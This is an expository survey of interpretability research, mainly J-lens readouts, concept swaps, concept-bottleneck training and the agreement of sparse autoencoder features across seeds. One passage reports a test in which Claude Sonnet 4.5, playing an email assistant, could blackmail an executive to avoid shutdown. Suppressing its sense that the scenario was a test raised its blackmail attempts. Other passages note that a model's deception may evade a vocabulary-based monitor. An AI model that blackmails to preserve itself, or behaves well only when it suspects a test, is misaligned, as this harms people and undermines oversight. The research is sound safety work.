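The J-space is the set of all states that can be built from a sparse combination of vectors, as in a sparse autoencoder. Each combination uses at most k vectors, usually no more than 25, and only positive amounts of each. For any other state, the nearest point in the J-space is its J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. Finding the nearest point exactly would be slow, so the researchers use an approximate search.

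With the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from before and k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The state (3, 4) belongs to the J-space because it lies on the third ray, but (4, 3) lies on none of them. The nearest point to (4, 3) in the J-space is 4.8 times the third direction, or (2.88, 3.84), which leaves a remainder of (1.12, −0.84). So despite its name, the J-space isn't a flat subspace that one could rotate into its own set of coordinates.

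The limit of 25 is based on how many J-lens vectors the researchers could add at each position before the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median was around 25. Those vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

The J-space is a very poor description of the whole state because it covers only a small part of it. By comparison, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%. The case for the J-space therefore depends on whether that small part is important, which most of the paper's experiments test.

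### Swapping one concept for another

The main experiment exchanges two concepts inside a state. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the concepts, let c be the state's coordinates along them, and let σ(c) be the same two numbers in reverse order. The new state is

r′ = r + V(σ(c) − c)

The coordinates come from the pseudoinverse of V, which accounts for the overlap between the two vectors. In the earlier example, "cat" was (1, 0), "happy" was (0.6, 0.8), and the state (3, 4) contained no "cat" and five units of "happy". Swapping the two coordinates gives five units of "cat" and no "happy", which is (5, 0). Any part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

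Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which names neither a spider nor an ant. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representations changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, replacing that step with a random alternative made the matching answer the model's top prediction 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

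Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, so the model was apparently using "spider" before it had worked out the number. If the "spider" vector simply contained some "8", the two swaps should have worked at the same depth.

A good reference direction should also work in more than one kind of sentence. The researchers made the same swaps, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different facts about the same thing. The right new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was weak in the readout. For numbers, this may mean that the model handles small numbers elsewhere or that its number directions don't line up with the number tokens.

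These results leave open whether the J-lens vectors are special or whether any direction for "spider" would do as well. To find out, the researchers built a direction for each middle step without using the J-lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the same concept. They then split each direction into its J-space component, which typically had 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. They repeated the swap on 90 prompts:

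| What they swapped | New answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space component only | 61% |
| The remainder only | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last two rows make this the paper's most convincing experiment. The remainder contains most of the variance but has less than half the effect, and most of that effect disappears if later layers can't copy the concept back into the J-space.

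A control with a random rotation also supports using the vocabulary as the reference. Some attention heads copy J-lens vectors strongly from one position to another without mixing them up. The researchers applied one random rotation to all the vectors, which preserved the angles between them, and found no comparable heads for the rotated set. The model's weights therefore seem to be tuned to the J-lens directions in particular, rather than to any set with the same angles between them.

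### Suppressing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was already likely to output next, so that any damage wouldn't come just from blocking the answer.

With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. Translation, summarising, analogies and decoding a simple cipher all dropped well below an undamaged Haiku 4.5. But multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage were hardly affected. Maths problems suffered less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then written down.

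The same split appeared when only one concept changed. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its J-lens readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

This limits what a vocabulary-based monitor can detect. If "Spanish" appears in the readout, the model may not be using that direction for the task, and suppressing the direction may not stop the behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space if the model has practised it enough.

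In one safety test, though, the readout led to a useful edit. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-lens readout as it read the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in most runs, so its suspicion of a test only partly explains its good behaviour.

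### Where in the model the lens works

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives meaningful readouts from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise. In later layers, the readouts switch to the next token, so the J-lens and the logit lens show nearly the same thing.

Either the early layers contain nothing that a word could describe, or they do and the lens can't read it. The researchers looked for evidence of a real change at 38% without using the lens. They blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% onwards, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached a threshold, then jumped to the other.

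So something does change at that depth. But a state that doesn't yet single out one country may still contain readable words, and later work suggests that early states do.

### Repairing the early layers

A 2026 post, *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, attributes the noise to errors that build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers. Its R-lens computes the same average as the J-lens but changes some of the derivatives, using rules from an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. These rules are meant to divide credit for a component's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the actual output.

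Ordinary derivatives don't split a gated neuron's activation into shares that add up to it. The earlier neuron had a gate product of 2, an input product of 3 and an activation of 5.3. If we credit each product with its value times its derivative, the gate gets 6.5 and the input gets 5.3, for a total of 11.8, more than twice the activation. Swish(2) is 2 × 0.88, and the R-lens treats the 0.88 as a constant and then halves each branch's share. Each branch then gets half the activation, about 2.6.

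Normalisation has the opposite problem. Doubling a state doesn't change its normalised version, so the derivative along the state's own direction is zero, and the state as a whole gets no credit. The R-lens restores this credit by treating the size of the state as a constant.

The post compared the two lenses on questions with a known unspoken concept, such as Mars in "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". Each lens's score was how often that concept appeared among its top ten tokens, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models but scored higher in all the others. Its lead grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters).

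Some of the differences are large. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at the word "sushi" by layer 2 in the R-lens and layer 14 in the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranks it in the top thousand. A lens that only listed common associations of the current word would also do well on these examples, so the more important evidence comes from removing directions. On 30 questions, removing the R-lens direction for the middle step usually reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models were an exception when directions were removed from only the first half of the layers.

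Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version, the J++ lens. The original J-lens weights every source position equally, even though some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts each layer's states into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, it found the intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, but they present the work as a preliminary update. Learning the weights also reintroduces some of the fitting that the J-lens avoided.

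### Limits that a better average doesn't fix

J depends on the texts used to compute the average as well as on the model. In the example with "spider" and "eight", a corpus containing only questions about legs would give an average of 4 for "eight" and 1 for "spider", and the same direction would get a different label. The Anthropic researchers varied the number of prompts and report that their qualitative results held. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on sample size, but it doesn't show whether they would hold for a different kind of text.

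The J-lens also seems to need a fairly capable model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that it did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer, even on a task chosen to suit it. After a refit on 150 sequences, the J-lens still ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first layer listed and gave it a single-digit rank only at the last. However, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and calls the lens useful but limited. The difference may come from the model's size, its age or the smaller sample of text, and two attempts aren't enough to tell which.

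Many concepts don't have a single token. "New Zealand" takes two, so its J-space description would have to combine the closest single words. The paper's measurements suggest that this is a real loss. In the working layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but in the earlier working layers it amplifies the most J-space-like autoencoder features even more. The researchers suspect that those features are closer to the model's true directions because they don't have to match a single token.

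An appendix to the paper extends the method to longer words and phrases, and *Template lens* implements the extension for Qwen3.6-27B. For a word w, its direction is

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state when the model is about to say w, μ is the overall average, Σ describes how states normally vary, and λ keeps the inverse stable. The method needs example states for each word, so it suits a chosen list of words better than an entire language. The released versions cover 12 words in a pilot and 175 words related to deception.

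A token's dictionary meaning can also be a poor guide to its role inside a model. The R-lens post reports that a Chinese phrase for "what is this?" appeared in the readout while a model was processing an English two-step question. The review of the J-lens paper reports that similar Chinese tokens, meaning "what does this mean", became active on ambiguous English sentences and seemed to affect how the model processed them. These directions may act as signals to work something out. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude from their labels that the model was thinking about a Chinese phrase.

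### Reading neurons in the vocabulary

The vocabulary can also label a model's weights, as in Shone and Dunlap's readings of whole neurons. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to split each neuron into several readable parts without running the model on any text.

The argument starts from the observation that a vector with a clear meaning strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest, so its vocabulary scores have high kurtosis. In a test on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

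Their method, ROTATE, takes a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a nearby vector v with higher kurtosis, by minimising

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first part rewards sharply peaked scores, and the second keeps v close to w. ROTATE reflects w in a mirror whose angle it learns to get v, so v always has the same length as w. Rotating a whole model leaves its scores unchanged, but this reflection changes one vector at a time, so that vector's scores do change. ROTATE then masks the tokens that contributed most and searches again, for 50 rounds. The resulting vectors are called vocabulary channels.

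To test a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe it and write 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. As a comparison, they split the same neurons using features from existing sparse autoencoders. They sampled 100 neurons from each of four layers:

| Model and layer | ROTATE channels that passed | Best autoencoder result | Random baseline |
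|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

The channels are clearly better than the alternatives, but in Gemma more than half of them fail. The autoencoders were also at some disadvantage, because they were trained to describe states in the residual stream rather than a neuron's weights. Combining the channel descriptions was more useful in practice, because the resulting descriptions of whole neurons won direct comparisons two to three times as often as those from existing methods.

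ROTATE doesn't measure how many functions a neuron has, because it runs 50 rounds on every neuron. It also uses the plain unembedding, so it makes the same assumption about coordinates as the logit lens. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where that assumption is reasonable, and the gains over the random baseline were largest in the middle and late layers.

### Decoders that write phrases and sentences

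Several methods resemble the prose descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train a second model to write. Activation oracles, for example, answer questions about an activation in ordinary language. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) defines a lens loosely enough to include some of these methods, since the output only has to be somewhat readable.

*Oracle Lens*, a small example, adds a trained adapter to Qwen3.6-27B and inserts an activation from layer 44 into a prompt that asks for the most important phrases the activation encodes. It can return "Statue of Liberty" or "New Zealand", which no single-token lens can. Its purpose is clearest when it returns "Adam Smith", a name the model represented internally but never output.

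Such decoders solve the single-token problem, but they weaken the grounding. With the J-lens, researchers can trace the score for "spider" to a particular direction and then swap or remove that direction. A decoder's answer comes from another large network that is good at producing plausible text, and that network may add details that usually go with a topic. A phrase from a decoder is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing on the original model.

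### What two models share

The vocabulary gives different models a common set of labels, but each model has its own directions for them. A copy of a model with its internal states rotated by Q shows why. If the original has the unembedding U and the average Jacobian J, the copy has UQᵀ and QJQᵀ, and its lens is their product, UJQᵀ. Applying this lens to the copy's state Qr gives UJr, the same readout as the original. Applying the original lens, UJ, to the copy's state would give UJQr, which is generally nonsense.

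Refitting therefore recovers the labels without knowledge of Q. This is the main practical advantage over a learned dictionary, where a second fit produces a new list of unnamed directions. Refitting a J-lens requires the model's weights and some unlabelled text, but nobody has to judge what each direction means.

One model's matrices can't be used directly on a separately developed model. In the public collection *jspace-lenses*, the lens for Llama 3.1 8B has 32 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, while the lens for Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with a width of 3,584. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a separate pair of lenses for each of its eight models. Different tokenizers also leave gaps in the labels, because a word has its own J-lens vector only in models whose tokenizer treats it as a single token.

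A shared word list can't show how similar the directions of two models are after a suitable rotation, or how far post-training moves them. It also doesn't guarantee that two models use a word in the same way. Swaps worked less often in Haiku 4.5 than in the two larger Claude models, so anyone who refits the lens on a new model also has to repeat the causal tests on it.

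## The case for imposing a basis during training

Anyone who looks for a basis in an already trained model must refit and retest it for every new model. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, so nothing in it favours directions that people can name. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this is why explanations found after training are unreliable. They cite evidence that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory explanations of the same input. They instead choose the concepts before training and add terms to the loss that tie the model's states to those concepts.

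### Tying concepts to axes with labels

This approach began with image classifiers. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network predicts a list of concepts from an image, such as "has wings", and a second network predicts the image's class from that list alone. The loss has a term for each:

loss = error on the class + λ × error on the concepts

If the second network is linear, each class score is a weighted sum of the concepts, so one can read off how much each concept contributed. The drawback is that, in the set-up that *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes, every training example needs a label for every concept.

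*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces the normalisation step in an existing layer with one that also whitens the activations, which means rescaling and decorrelating them until they vary equally in every direction. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so the module can rotate them to line up each concept's example images with that concept's axis. Chen and colleagues report that this doesn't hurt the classifier's accuracy.

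Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, needed far fewer labels, though they worked only with tiny networks. Each network compresses a colour into a vector z with four or five entries, scales z to length 1, and then rebuilds the colour. They decided in advance that red should lie along v = (1, 0, 0, 0), and added two terms to the reconstruction error, each with its own weight:

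separation = average of (z · z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of colours

anchoring = 1 − z · v, for colours labelled red

Because the dot product is raised to the power of 100, the separation term affects only states that nearly coincide. A pair with a dot product of 0.99 adds 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 adds only 0.00003. The anchoring term pulls labelled reds towards v and has no effect on other states. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough, and all 60 random seeds produced the planned arrangement.

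Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of z along v while the network runs, and ablation permanently sets the weights into and out of the first coordinate to zero. The table shows how much the reconstruction error rose from 0.00.

| Training | Removal method | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring only | Ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 |
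| Anchoring and repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring and repulsion | Ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Answering with random colours would give an error of about 0.33 for red, so ablation removed red completely. With anchoring alone, ablation also removed cyan. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, and the network had apparently put it at the other end of the red axis, which the anchoring term doesn't prevent. Adding a repulsion term fixed this by pushing every colour off that axis while the anchoring term pulls labelled reds back.

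The figures in the table somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Fraser and Wielopolski picked one model of each design from the 60 for its selectivity. Ablation was less consistent across all the runs. The colour networks also have no residual stream, and the researchers leave open whether a transformer's residual connections could carry an anchored concept around the constraint.

### A language model with named concepts

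Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, released a language model with a built-in concept layer in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its input context, to concepts and to training data. The model has 8 billion parameters and fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of always predicting the next one.

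Madsen and colleagues first had to define the concepts. They had a language model tag millions of passages, grouped nearly 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus. The concept names are decent but imperfect. When people saw only the words most associated with a concept, they rated it recognisable 55% of the time and incoherent 17% of the time.

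The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding. It splits the final state h into three parts:

h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + (the same kind of sum for unnamed concepts) + remainder

Each K is a learned vector for one named concept, and each k is an amount between 0 and 1. The model also learns about 100,000 unnamed concepts without labels. Because the unembedding is linear, every token's score splits exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder.

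The training loss has four terms, with weights on the last three:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model fills in the masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the amounts with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the passage's masked tokens. If two tokens have amounts of 0.5 and 0.4, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
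- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to match whatever the labelled ones leave over, so that the remainder stays small.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

To measure the benefit, Madsen and colleagues had another language model rate how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes fit the concept's name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5. None of the four losses directly rewards this match, so the score is some evidence that the vectors mean what their names suggest. Scores on this and three other measures improved with more training compute.

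The loss in performance from the concept layer is harder to measure. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That comparison doesn't isolate the layer's effect, because the models also differ in compute, data and architecture. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and conclude that it shifts the scaling trend by a small, fixed amount. These paired models are better evidence, but the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models distort the trend.

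The layer also constrains only the final state. Everything the model computes in earlier layers is as unlabelled as in any other transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Architectures that favour separate units

Labels aren't the only way to make axes meaningful. A designer can instead make it costly for a model to spread a feature over many neurons, and leave the model to decide which features get a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this by changing the activation function of the MLP to

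SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest inputs. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature on a single neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over four neurons loses most of it.

SoLU by itself made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after it restored performance to the level of ordinary models, at sizes up to 50 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues examined 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. With 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons in ordinary models were interpretable,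 compared with about 60% in SoLU models. At 64 layers, the increase was smaller, from 33% to 42%.

The LayerNorm step that restored performance may also have brought back the spread-out features. SoLU turns (1, 1, −1, −1) into roughly (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), which is much smaller than its output for (4, 0, 0, 0). LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and rescales, which gives (1, 1, −1, −1) again. Both outputs now have the same length, so later layers can read the spread-out feature as easily as the one on a single neuron.

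Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron for the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand, and after LayerNorm the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result agrees with the arithmetic. They later became more pessimistic about the 60% figure too, because it covers only the strongest activations.

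*Codebook Features* (2023) goes further and replaces a component's output with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook. This resembles a learned dictionary, except that the network has to compute with the approximation, so there is no reconstruction error left unexplained. The method applies codebooks to the outputs of attention heads or MLPs before those outputs join the residual stream. The stream still adds up contributions from many layers, so it isn't limited to a few codes.

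### Training with almost no weights

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the weights instead of the activations in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every update they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

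Limiting the number of nonzero weights gives the residual stream the special axes that it normally lacks. A neuron with the input vector (1, 0) has one nonzero weight. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the same neuron needs (0.71, 0.71), which has two. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, a typical rotation would make almost every weight nonzero, which would violate the limit. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs is still allowed because it doesn't change the number of nonzero weights.

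Gao and colleagues measured the gain on 20 simple coding tasks by searching for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. One circuit uses just nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its neurons detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

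Another circuit is stronger evidence for the method because it led to a correct prediction. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

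Single weights also seem easier to explain in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. However, Gao and colleagues found that concepts in the more complex tasks were often still spread over several units that also had other roles.

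A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, between their states. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, on code ending in "return True", the same method made the dense model more likely to add a colon instead of starting a new line, but the effect was weaker.

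### Information that nobody named

The main objection to any imposed basis is that a model can use information that the names of the axes don't describe. That information may lie in other directions, or it may share a named axis, as cyan did. In concept models, this is usually called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, as when a concept's activation holds more information about the right answer than the concept's true label does.

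A test with handwritten digits shows how this can happen. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) used a network that predicts only whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, and tested whether a classifier could tell odd digits from even ones using those two outputs. With true yes-or-no labels, the classifier would get the 4s and 5s right and have to guess the other eight digits, so its accuracy would be about 60%. But the network's outputs are graded, so a 9 might score 0.2 for "is a 4" because of its shape while a 0 scores 0.01, and the classifier can use the difference. The "is a 4" output roughly preserved the direction in which the images varied most, so it held information about all the digits.

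Leakage persisted when the researchers trained the concept predictor before considering any task, when they added unlabelled dimensions to absorb the extra information, and when they used concept whitening. It is easy to miss because it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes detecting it by giving a classifier only the concepts least related to the answer, once as the model's activations and once as true labels. If the classifier does better with the activations, they must contain information that the labels don't.

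Leakage can be avoided, at least in image classifiers with complete concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carried no information about the image or its class. A model that still classifies well after this must be getting its information from another source. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one that replaced the predicted concepts with true ones. A "label-free" design leaked strongly because its classifier takes graded activations as input.

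Language is a harder case because no list of concepts is complete. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), one proposed cause of leakage is a concept layer too small to represent everything in the input. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that a model trained with 33,732 named concepts also learned thousands outside that list, including British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode.

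The best reply is that a basis doesn't have to be complete if researchers can see how much it misses. Steerling's unnamed concepts give the extra information a separate place where researchers can look for it. Madsen and colleagues also randomly drop the remainder during training, which discourages the model from relying on it. They sometimes replace the predicted amounts of the named concepts with the true labels, because the language-modelling loss can't push extra information into a label.

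These are sensible precautions, but the published measurements don't show that most of the contribution to the model's token scores comes from named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to those scores, but that figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contributed 2 units, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the concept layer's share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, even though the named concepts contributed only a quarter of the total.

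The independence measure is also limited because it detects only linear correlation. Suppose a named amount takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and an unnamed amount is 1 when the named amount is 0 or 1, and 0 when it is 0.5. Their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the unembedding is linear, which is reasonable for dividing up a token's score. But the measure can't show whether the amount for "sports" also encodes something else, such as gender, which is their own example of leakage.

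For monitoring, a high reading on a named axis is more useful than a low one. A high reading for "deception" would be a good reason to look closer, provided the concept has passed tests on the relevant kind of text. A low reading wouldn't rule deception out, because the model might represent it in the unnamed concepts or the remainder.

### What two models would share

Only methods that use labels fix in advance what an axis will mean in the next model. SoLU and sparse weights can make a model's axes clearer, but which feature ends up on which axis still depends on the random seed, so someone would have to label a second model from scratch.

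Anchoring fixes a concept's direction. All 60 of Fraser and Wielopolski's colour networks placed red along the first axis, so a red detector that reads the first coordinate could work in all of them without a fitted rotation. Steerling's design fixes less. Concept 500 has the same name in every model trained with the same library, whatever the model's width. Madsen and colleagues present this shared interface as an answer to the differences between training runs, but each run still learns its own vector for the concept. A monitor that reads the concept's amount could be reused in another model, although its threshold would need checking, but a steering vector would have to come from the new model.

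Anchoring some axes would still leave most of a large model's space free. If two models with 4,096 dimensions shared 100 anchored axes, specifying a rotation of the other 3,996 dimensions would still take about 8.0 million independent numbers, compared with 8.4 million if nothing were anchored. Giving several models the same frozen input and output weights also provides common reference points, but the layers in between can still develop differently. All these methods require control over training, so they offer little to someone who has to monitor a finished model, unless bridges like those of Gao and colleagues turn out to work at a much larger scale.

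## Whether repeated fits on one model find the same features

Anchoring sets a direction before training starts, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions starting from random weights. If a model has one true dictionary, two autoencoders fitted to the same states should both find it, even with different random seeds. Because both are fitted to the same model, differences between models in width, tokenizer or training data can't explain a mismatch between their dictionaries.

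In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty to reconstruct GPT-2 small's internal states had similar features under different seeds. Dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's output had less similar features, apparently because many different sets of features could produce the same output. The features were similar again when the dictionaries were also trained to reproduce the activations of later layers. Later studies, most of them using the top-k rule, have found much less agreement between seeds, and researchers disagree about why.

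### Measuring agreement

The order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary, so comparing two fits requires matching their entries first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. Both dictionaries use the same coordinates, so neither needs to be rotated. A pair counts as shared if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees.

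Suppose one fit has three directions in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and a second fit has directions at 10, 95 and 170 degrees. The best one-to-one pairing matches them in order, with cosines of 0.98, 0.82 and 0.64. A looser rule matches each direction in the first fit with its nearest neighbour in the second, even if two directions share a neighbour. This rule matches both 60 and 120 degrees with 95, which raises the third cosine from 0.64 to 0.91.

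| Threshold | Shared, one-to-one | Shared, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The same two fits therefore agree on all their features or only a third of them, depending on the threshold. The choice of pairing rule matters less in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of features matched by the two rules overlapped by 98%.

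A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the nearest of 131,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07. But 0.7 is still a loose threshold for calling two features the same, because about half of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

Some studies report the average cosine instead of the share above a threshold, and the two are easy to confuse. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the matched pairs are identical and the rest are at right angles, or that every pair is 60 degrees apart and none passes a threshold of 0.7. Neither number measures what a feature does. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also measuring the share of matched pairs that have the same effect on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, that share rose between layers 6 and 11.

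### How much two fits have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of the test. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder vector and its dictionary direction both matched the same feature in the other fit, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The first comparison used two top-k dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. The matched pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, one with high cosine similarity and one with low. By the strict test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, they shared 30%.

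Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart in another fit. Across nine fits on the Pythia model, about 35% of an average dictionary's features still had none in the other eight. Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose used more entries or a larger k, and rose when they trained for longer. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than top-k ones did, even at similar sparsity, which helps reconcile these results with the earlier ones from Braun and colleagues.

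Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions of where it would activate, based on its description, were correct 86.5% of the time. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single fit misses some interpretable features, and that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's states rather than a list of the features the model uses.

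### Interpretable features in random models

An interpretable feature that appears in only one fit could be real and missed by the other fits, but a good description is weaker evidence for that than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted dictionaries to Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each feature.

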